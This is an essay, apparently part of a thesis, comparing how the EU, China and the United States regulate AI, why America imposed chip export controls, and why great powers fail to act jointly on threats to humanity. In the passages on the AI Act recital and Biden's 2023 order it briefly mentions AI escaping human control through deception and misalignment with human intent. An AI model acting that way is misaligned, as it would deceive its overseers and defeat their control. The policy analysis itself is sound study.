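Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI when she sought the presidency of the European Commission in 2019. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum* accompanying the proposal, the Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The Commission noted that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and feared that these would split the market and leave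 companies unsure of the law.

This legal basis probably had a large effect on the result. The EU can legislate only where the member states have given it powers in the treaties, and they have kept national security for themselves. Even if the European Commission had been fully convinced that AI could end humanity, it would still have needed to write a law about something else. The market was the obvious choice because the EU's powers are broadest there.

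The EU's method came from product law. A company that wants to sell a medical device in the EU first checks it against legal requirements and keeps documents to prove it. For riskier devices, an independent organisation called a notified body inspects the evidence. The company then puts the CE mark on the device and sells it, and national authorities can order it off the market if it turns out to be dangerous. The European Commission proposed the same sequence for AI systems with a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as those that sort job applicants.

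Under the European Commission's proposal, inspectors would check AI inside machinery, medical devices or toys against the new requirements during the assessment that the product already needed. Cars and aircraft came under an older type of product law, so the proposal would not apply to them directly. The final Act kept the connection to existing product law, and under its ninth recital, high-risk rules should be consistent with the EU's 2008 product legislation (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

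The link also suggests a simpler reason why "health" scores high in the word counts. Article 114 requires the European Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals that concern health, safety, the environment or consumers. Drafters who use this legal basis repeat the wording, and the first article of the AI Act provides for a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights". This supports an institutional explanation, and a treaty article that anyone can look up and date is much better evidence for it than a logic inferred from word counts.

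European politicians were already worried about AI before 2023. In October 2020 the member states asked for action on bias, opacity, "a certain degree of unpredictability" and partly autonomous behaviour. A compromise text from the Council of the EU shows that by November 2021 they wanted to extend the ban on social scoring to companies and were arguing about when the police could use live face recognition. These concerns were about rights and fairness in particular uses of AI, and they fitted a law that sorts uses by risk.

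The Act's sorting by use suited general-purpose models less well, because a chatbot has no single use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and after hard bargaining in 2023, legislators added separate duties for the most capable models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

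In European law, the warnings are most visible in the passage that explains systemic risk. *Recital 110*, the European Commission's web copy of that passage, mentions chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Nothing in the 2021 proposal's aims resembles this. The recital attributes the concern to "international approaches", which suggests that drafters took it from the discussion abroad. A preamble alone can't show that the warnings caused the duties, and ChatGPT would have put pressure on legislators anyway. But without the warnings, it is hard to explain why a market law mentions alignment.

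The new duties still took the form of the old law. The Act's definition of systemic risk, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists a model's "significant impact on the Union market" before public health, safety and society. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, the usual tool of European product law. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion makes sense in a law whose authority comes from the market, but it is strange if the fear is that developers will lose control of a system, since that could happen in a laboratory before anyone sells it.

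The EU was still working within product law when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the Act and the rules on civil aviation and machinery in one regulation.

The EU regulates AI by the same method it uses for machinery, where European companies are among the largest in the world. Having few frontier developers to protect is therefore a poor explanation of the form the AI law took, though it may explain why European governments accepted strict rules.

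### China's filing and assessment rules

China's AI regulation grew out of its control of online information. The leading regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises internet content. In 2018 it and the police ministry began to require security assessments from online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". These are services that many people could use to spread news or organise, such as forums, blogs and live streaming.

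The regulators then applied this category to one technology after another. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm serves such a platform has had to file it with the government within ten working days of launch, giving the service's name, the type of algorithm and the company's own risk assessment. In January 2023, similar duties began to apply to "deep synthesis", which covers fake video, cloned voices and generated text. Providers also had to label some of the results.

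China's regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version took effect that August. Any generative service with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, the phrase from 2018, must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. Content must also respect "core socialist values". Companies that build a model without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt.

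Under a February 2024 technical guideline for the assessment, providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Another set contains questions the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of the time. The first group of risks the guideline lists is content that violates core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the government.

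These rules are better evidence for Guo and Zhang's description of China than their network is. Officials already had a filing system, a test for which services mattered, and an agency that routinely checked content, and they applied all three to chatbots. But the contrast between logics hides a similarity between these rules and the AI Act. Both mainly take effect when a company offers AI to others, so both do little about dangers inside a developer's own laboratory, even though very different institutions wrote them.

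Concern about loss of control entered Chinese policy later, most clearly in the revised safety framework of 2025. That framework is guidance, whereas the filing rules, which reflect the older concern with public opinion, are legally binding.

A lack of companies to protect also does not easily explain China's rules. In 2022 China had some of the world's largest internet companies, and its rules on recommendation algorithms applied directly to their main products.

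### American agencies and orders

Congress has never given one agency power over AI as such. Existing regulators cover particular uses. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about an AI product. For everything else, the federal government has relied mostly on standards and presidential orders. In 2019, Donald Trump told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan for AI standards. Through a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress asked NIST for a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it two years later as voluntary guidance.

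All of this predates the warnings of 2023 and fits the picture of sectors that manage their own risks. Biden's executive order of October 2023 fits less well, because it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. By using a wartime production law to inspect the work of software companies, Biden moved some way from market liberalism, though he was still using powers that Congress had granted.

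The order was also easier to undo than a statute. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, without a vote in Congress. Repealing the AI Act would require the European Commission to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and the member states to pass it. This difference comes from rules about who can make and repeal laws, which are much older than the debate about AI, so it isn't evidence of how strongly either side believed the warnings.

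Those rules also explain American policy better than a national attachment to markets does. The FDA stops companies from selling a new drug until they have shown it is safe and effective, which is as strict as anything in the AI Act. Congress created the safety part of that power in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. American officials have checked products before sale where a statute allows it, but no federal statute gives them that power over general-purpose AI.

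### Form and timing

The older institutions can't explain on their own why all three governments turned to general-purpose or generative AI in 2023. By then, the EU's product framework dated back to 2008 and China's security assessments to 2018, while the US Defense Production Act was over seventy years old. The two obvious candidate explanations are the release of ChatGPT, which is a material change, and the warnings that followed it.

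China offers the best chance to separate them. Its draft rules of April 2023 covered political content, discrimination, personal data and false information, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. The regulators seem to have reacted to a popular new product that could generate text they did not want people to read. ChatGPT and its Chinese imitators are enough to explain that reaction.

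The influence of the warnings is clearer in the United States. Biden's order defined the models of most concern partly by their potential to help with biological weapons or to escape human control through deception, wording that would not have come from consumer protection law. The reporting duty could perhaps have come from ordinary concern about a powerful new technology, but the definition shows that warnings of much worse dangers had reached the drafters.

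## Why did national-security arguments lead to chip export controls?

American officials can stop a company from selling China the chips used to train AI models, but no federal law lets them stop a company from releasing a model they consider dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of a defence bill. The act lets BIS list products, require licences to export them and change its rules without first asking for public comment.

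Since October 2022, BIS has used these powers to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, the clearest case of an AI policy that departs from ordinary trade rules. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, countries may not normally ban exports, except to protect essential security interests. When China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to judge national-security matters. The controls bind companies and cover a narrow range of goods that AI developers can hardly do without.

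### Where the leverage came from

Companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the hardest steps in making AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was arguing against the controls, so he had a reason to stress the loss, but the 95% figure suggests that China had relied heavily on one foreign supplier.

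Nvidia has no factories, so TSMC makes its chips, mostly in Taiwan. In a 2021 report, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors and South Korea had the rest.

TSMC in turn needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Other essential tools come from firms such as Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

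American law gives the United States leverage over this supply chain. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, it claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a Taiwanese factory to get an American licence before it supplies a Chinese customer. In October 2023, BIS imposed this kind of requirement for 13 Chinese entities involved in chip design, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. BIS added to these rules in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

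China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it makes AI processors for Huawei on less advanced DUV machines. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* think only about 40% of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The controls had been in force for more than two years by then and may have widened the gap, so we can't infer from these shares how much leverage Washington had at the start. The 2019 figure for Taiwan is better evidence because it predates the controls.

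### The rules of 2022 to 2025

The National Security Commission on AI, which wrote about AI largely in terms of adversaries, recommended in 2021 that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced lithography machines from China. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough and that, for advanced chips, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

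Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS issued a rule requiring licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. The rule also limited how American citizens and residents could help Chinese factories produce such chips. BIS would normally refuse these licences rather than weigh each sale on its merits.

The 2022 limit depended on a chip's speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were just as fast but had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test and relying mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, for example,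 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the new limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls beyond China with the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered some model weights. Its stated aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving access to countries that accepted security conditions. That month, BIS also issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated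 Circuits* (2025), a rule on the checks that chip factories should make.

Most of the diffusion rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, after protests from industry and allied governments.

### Why October 2022?

Securitisation theory offers a straightforward explanation of the chip export controls. Officials named an adversary and presented the nation as in danger, and they already had the legal powers to act. A material explanation is that the United States and its allies controlled goods in the supply chain that China could not replace, and rivalry with China made it worthwhile to withhold them.

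Neither explanation accounts well for why the controls came in October 2022. The leverage existed by 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from selling an EUV machine to China. Rivalry was already intense then. A material explanation therefore needs something that changed shortly before October 2022. One candidate is SMIC's progress. Analysts reported in July 2022 that it had made a chip with more advanced features than many had expected. Washington had also recently used its foreign product rules against Huawei and Russia, so officials had reason to think the tool would work.

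The securitisation account has a similar problem, because the commission had made its argument more than a year before the rule. Sullivan's speech came only three weeks before the rule, probably too late to have caused it. Officials don't usually draft technical regulations of this length that quickly, so he was more likely preparing listeners for a decision the administration had already made. Security arguments could still have persuaded officials in private during 2021 and 2022, but to show that, we would need records of who changed their mind and why.

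It is also unclear which audience accepted the claim. BIS did not need a vote in Congress, and the public had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. Floyd's objection that securitisation does not require an audience's approval is strongest in cases like this. In 2018, Congress approved a general power over exports without knowing that a later administration would use it to keep AI chips out of China, though a defender of the theory could still count that vote as formal support given in advance. Under these institutional rules, the chip controls avoided the new legislative vote that Senator Wiener's bills in California faced.

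The first controls also came before both ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so existential framing had little to do with them. They were about what China might do with AI, mainly for its military, and would make sense to someone who thought AI was perfectly safe in American hands. We therefore can't use them to judge whether governments act on warnings that AI threatens humanity.

### Selling chips in the name of security

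Officials kept using the language of national security while they relaxed the controls and let more chips through. If security arguments sustained the controls, we would expect officials to have stopped making those arguments, or made them less often, before relaxing the controls.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, and in July it promised to grant them. Huang then agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers", with 25% going to the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and more than six times the H20's score.

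In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it stopped presuming that it should refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips and would instead consider each application. BIS justified the change by the need "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Exporters had to show that their sales would not delay any American customer's order, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the exporter had sold for use in the United States.

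These conditions fit a contest between nations, since someone who feared AI itself would have little reason to make sure that American developers got their chips first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, also defended the sales in terms of national competition, arguing in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, selling chips protects the American lead because Chinese firms that buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. Three years earlier, Sullivan had wanted to protect the same lead by withholding chips.

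Security language can justify both selling chips and refusing to sell them, so it doesn't explain either decision well. A defender of the theory might say that a different speaker made a different securitising move, presenting Chinese self-sufficiency as the threat. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why officials preferred the new argument. Nvidia's months of lobbying are an obvious candidate. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

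Although officials still described the H200 as a security matter, the payments suggest that the government had partly gone back to treating it as ordinary commerce. Governments often take a share of trade, but it would be odd to accept 25% of the price of something that threatened the nation's survival. The change looks like partial desecuritisation, which a study that only counted security words would miss.

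A material account does better here. By 2026 Nvidia had newer and faster chips, Blackwell and Rubin, which stayed banned, so the United States gave up less by selling the H200 than it would have two years earlier. Trump seems to think in these terms. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes an interview in which he suggested that Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. China had also shown in 2025 that it could retaliate by restricting minerals.

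The scale of the approvals became public only in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips in about six months, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868, nearly a third of them to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

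Far fewer chips arrived in China, at least at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". China was limiting imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Formal American policy had become much looser, but much of its effect depended on Chinese policy.

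### The tightening of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against renting chips in other countries, a common way round the controls. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP, roughly the computing power of 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. The rule also formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, though it brought back the idea of controlling chips well outside China.

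It had effects almost immediately. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips. Nvidia separately announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason.

BIS said the rule was meant to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Officials had said much the same while they were loosening the controls, so this justification can't explain why they tightened them in November. The supply chain had not changed suddenly either, and China could still retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

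A scandal is the most likely trigger. That month Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, though he was back in his job 11 days later. Bills to restrict chip technology that had been stuck in Congress for more than a year then began to advance. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed to add three of them to the annual defence bill. The defence bill still had to pass, but it has passed every year for half a century.

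In securitisation terms, the scandal may have mattered because it weakened Huang as an opponent of the controls. The year before, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded legislators to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. The reports did not weaken the logic of Huang's case for selling chips to China, but they made him a much less useful ally for a politician. The Copenhagen School's facilitating conditions include the standing of the person who issues a warning, and this episode suggests that the standing of those who oppose it matters too.

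Institutions also affected the outcome. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS. So the same administration, with the same stated view of the threat, could approve hundreds of thousands of chips in the spring and tighten access in the autumn, depending partly on which department had more influence.

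### Persuasion or dependence?

American controls would have worked less well if China could have bought chipmaking machines elsewhere. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in talks with Washington to restrict exports of this equipment, and both introduced controls that year. The Dutch extended their existing controls on EUV machines to include the best DUV machines, while Japan covered 23 types of equipment.

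If Washington had persuaded its allies that China was a threat, we would expect them to call it one and keep up the controls without much pressure. Allies that acted because they depended on the United States would probably follow its lead, do no more than necessary, and resist when the controls hurt them more.

The timing suggests that both governments' controls depended on the American rule, since both acted within ten months of it. Neither named China as the target, but this is weak evidence that they did not fear China, because a government that did might avoid naming it to reduce the risk of retaliation. The Dutch intelligence service said in April 2023 that China was the greatest threat to the country's economic security, so Dutch officials had some reasons of their own to restrict exports.

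Japan and the Netherlands, both US allies, adopted broadly similar chip export controls in the same year, after pressure from the United States. Unlike the Netherlands, which is on the other side of the world, Japan has a territorial dispute with China and sees the Chinese navy as a nearby military threat. If threat perception had been decisive, Japan should have acted sooner or gone much further. That points towards American influence, though two cases can't rule out that the United States persuaded each country with different arguments.

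The 2023 controls also let the Dutch please Washington without much immediate harm to ASML, their most valuable technology company. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, as Chinese companies bought the older DUV machines that remained legal.

The MATCH Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would remove that option by covering many more DUV machines and stopping ASML from servicing equipment at designated Chinese factories. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department could have to restrict the foreign companies' products itself. The deadline suggests that legislators did not expect allies to agree on the merits.

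This time the Dutch objected openly. Their foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14% to 15%. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and wants to decide on licences case by case, but it has not proposed to drop its own controls. It seems to accept some of the American argument, as long as the economic cost is not too high.

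China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and an even larger share of Tokyo Electron's, so Japan has proportionally more sales at stake than the Netherlands. If cost drives resistance, Japan should object at least as strongly. If Japan accepts the bill because it fears China more, persuasion or shared threat perception would be a more plausible explanation than the events of 2023 suggest. But Japan also relies on American troops for its defence, so even quiet acceptance would not show which explanation is right.

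### China's rare earths

China has its own chokepoint, since it refines 91% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of the magnets that contain them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but the International Energy Agency published the same figures for 2024. Manufacturers need these magnets for electric motors, missiles and many other products.

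In December 2024, just after the United States expanded its chip controls, China banned exports to American buyers of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it also required export licences for seven rare earths, and in October it widened the requirement. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce in Busan at the end of October, and China suspended many of the restrictions for a year. China has since extended the suspensions into January 2027 but still bans sales to the American military.

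The United States also made a concession by suspending a new rule that would have extended its controls to companies owned by firms on its blacklists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. The government treated a security measure as something it could trade for minerals, much as Trump treated the H200 as something to bargain over.

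Chinese experts use security language for these controls too. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, says they help safeguard national security. But their timing follows American actions and trade talks more closely than any change in the danger that gallium exports pose to China. When Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, China threatened countermeasures, but eight days later it extended its suspension of the mineral controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thought that restoring the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. A government with enough leverage to impose such controls may still prefer to hold them in reserve.

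American officials call both chips and minerals such as rare earths a national security priority, and China is the main rival in each case. They restrict exports of chips, whose supply the United States and its allies control. For rare earths, whose supply China controls, they try to increase domestic production and ask other countries to diversify their suppliers. Similar warnings about the same adversary led to different policies, and the simplest explanation is the difference in who controls the supply.

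## Why have the great powers not acted jointly on a threat to humanity?

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to how companies develop AI, even though both signed a statement in 2023 that it could do catastrophic harm. Export controls on chips and minerals set one country's security against another's, but a danger to everyone ought to give rivals a common reason to act. In his 2022 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, the international relations scholar Nathan Sears tried to explain why states repeatedly decline to take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilisation. He called this *macrosecuritisation failure*.

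OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and Sears died in March 2023. Nearly all diplomacy on advanced AI has therefore happened since he finished the theory, so that diplomacy is a fairer test of the theory than the cases he used to build it.

### Humanity or the nation

Nobody speaks for humanity as a minister speaks for a nation, and no world legislature can authorise extraordinary measures. Sears concluded that the great powers together decide whether a claim that something threatens humanity succeeds. If one of them refuses, the others have no authority to overrule it.

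He thought that two accounts of a danger compete for leaders' attention. In *humanity securitisation*, the technology endangers everyone and states should restrain it together. In *national securitisation*, the danger is a rival who has the technology, and the remedy is to stay ahead. When the humanity account prevails among the great powers, it can make agreement possible. When the national account prevails, they fear each other more than the common danger. Futerman used this argument to criticise Aschenbrenner.

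Sears named three variables that influence which account prevails:

1. How stable the distribution of power between states is.
2. How much power securitising actors have over audiences inside each state, and what interests those actors have.
3. What political leaders believe about the threat.

The distribution of power is a material condition, since it depends on who has weapons, money and technology. When power is shifting, a state that is catching up expects to lose from a freeze, while the leader worries that its rival will cheat and overtake it. Domestic interests are also partly material, for instance when a company profits from the technology. Sears therefore never claimed that a more persuasive narrative is enough to prevail. In another paper, he defined a great power materially, as a state able to endanger humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and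 AI, and found that only China, Russia and the United States qualified.

Including material conditions makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Three variables that can each help or hinder agreement produce eight possible combinations, and Sears had only three cases, one of which was unfinished. These are too few to show how much each variable contributes, or whether the contest between the two accounts adds anything to what the distribution of power already explains.

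### The bomb, 1942–1946

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project, because he expected secrecy to cause an arms race. They refused. After Hiroshima, international control gained official support, and in March 1946 a report for the State Department proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. The report argued that inspections alone would fail, because much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb.

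Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses these words as an epigraph. Few securitising moves on behalf of humanity have been clearer than Baruch's.

Baruch's terms favoured his own country more than his language suggested. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could go no further without Soviet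 consent.

The balance of power explains much of this without securitisation theory. Only the United States had the bomb, so Baruch's plan would have preserved its monopoly during the transition. Gromyko's plan would have ended that monopoly while the Soviet Union was secretly working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. Each government wanted the steps taken in the order that would protect it if the other cheated, even if it fully accepted that nuclear war might destroy civilisation.

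Sears's account fits these events, since both sides put national security first. But national securitisation may only describe their bargaining positions, not cause them. To show that it caused them, we would need evidence that leaders who thought more about humanity would have accepted a worse position.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a different explanation, based on how governments think about time. A warning of extinction implies that humanity's time could run out, whereas the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that it won't. They argue that officials resolve this conflict by "eternalizing" the danger, coming to regard it as something humanity can live with forever. They find this in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in climate negotiations between 1987 and 1992. Their account describes well how people got used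 to the bomb. As an explanation of why talks fail, it is hard to reconcile with any talks that succeeded, because those took place under the same system of states.

### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

The great powers did act jointly on a threat to humanity in the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain proposed in 1968 to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons whether or not others did, and the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention on 10 April 1972. It bans the development and possession of these weapons "for the sake of all mankind", in the words of its preamble.

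The three variables were more favourable than in 1946. The two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces and were entering détente, so neither expected a biological weapon to change their relative position. Nixon believed he would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Many Americans were angry about chemical and biological programmes, especially after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in 1968.

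But biological weapons also seemed much less useful to an army than nuclear ones. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. Nixon's government had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and it had reason to worry that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This national security argument led to a ban.

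Comparing several weapons from the same period helps to separate the effect of a weapon's usefulness from that of the balance of power, because the leaders and the balance were the same for all of them.

| Weapon | Danger to humanity | Apparent military value around 1970 | What the superpowers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Possible, if a disease spread worldwide | Doubtful | Ban in 1972 |
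| Chemical | Very unlikely | Moderate, especially on a battlefield | Ban in 1993 |
| Nuclear | Real, in a large war | High | Limits on some missiles and defences in 1972, but no ban |

The superpowers' choices of which weapons to ban matched military value more closely than danger to humanity. They kept nuclear weapons, the most likely to end civilisation, and banned biological weapons, which their generals valued least. A stable balance between the superpowers may have been necessary for the 1972 agreements, but it didn't produce a nuclear ban. The balance may also explain part of the delay in banning chemical weapons, which lasted until 1993, after the Cold War had ended. Governments gave verification as a reason for that delay, but the biological treaty had no verification system.

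A weapon's usefulness doesn't fully explain whether governments give it up. American field trials in the 1960s suggested that biological weapons could affect very large areas. The Soviet Union evidently thought them worth having, because after signing the convention it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The two governments judged the same kind of weapon differently, so Sears's third variable, the beliefs of leaders, may also matter. The convention was formally binding joint action for humanity, but its success is doubtful because one of the two main parties broke it from the beginning.

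### When agreement comes too late

The failure of 1946 had lasting effects, since no great power has ever given up its nuclear weapons. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, examines why a technology that could end civilisation is so hard to remove once states have it.

Part of its answer is that agreement on the danger came late. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened all humanity and whether it required extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely recognised, armed forces, alliances and defence budgets depended on the weapon. This is an example of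 the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects and has become hard to change by the time they know more.

The other part of the answer is that each government can reasonably expect to benefit from nuclear deterrence and leave office before it fails. Many people believe that deterrence makes major wars rarer, although a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure were 1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term but about 63% over a century. Surveys from the Cold War and later suggest that the public thinks about the risk in a similar way. Many Americans and Russians have believed that nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing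 about it.

The article says only that the same pattern may apply to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung earns them five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. If each step adds only a small risk, somebody will probably take it. Making AI safe once might not end the danger, because safety may be a matter of degree, and a system that is safe today may not stay so after years of changes.

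Sears's variables leave out lock-in. He made the outcome depend on whether great powers agree, but the history of the bomb suggests that it also depends on when they agree. If the United States and China agreed in 2035 that advanced AI endangered humanity, their economies and armed forces might by then be unable to do without it.

### Who gets to speak for humanity?

Olaf Corry, who proposed the concept of riskification, and Tom Hobson are not sure that joint action is desirable. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) discuss a 2020 article in which Sears argued for "existential security", a policy that would protect humanity in the way national security protects the state. They object that calling humanity the thing in danger is itself a securitising move, and that someone has to decide who counts as humanity and how to protect it. In practice this would probably be the states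 that are already powerful, and Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

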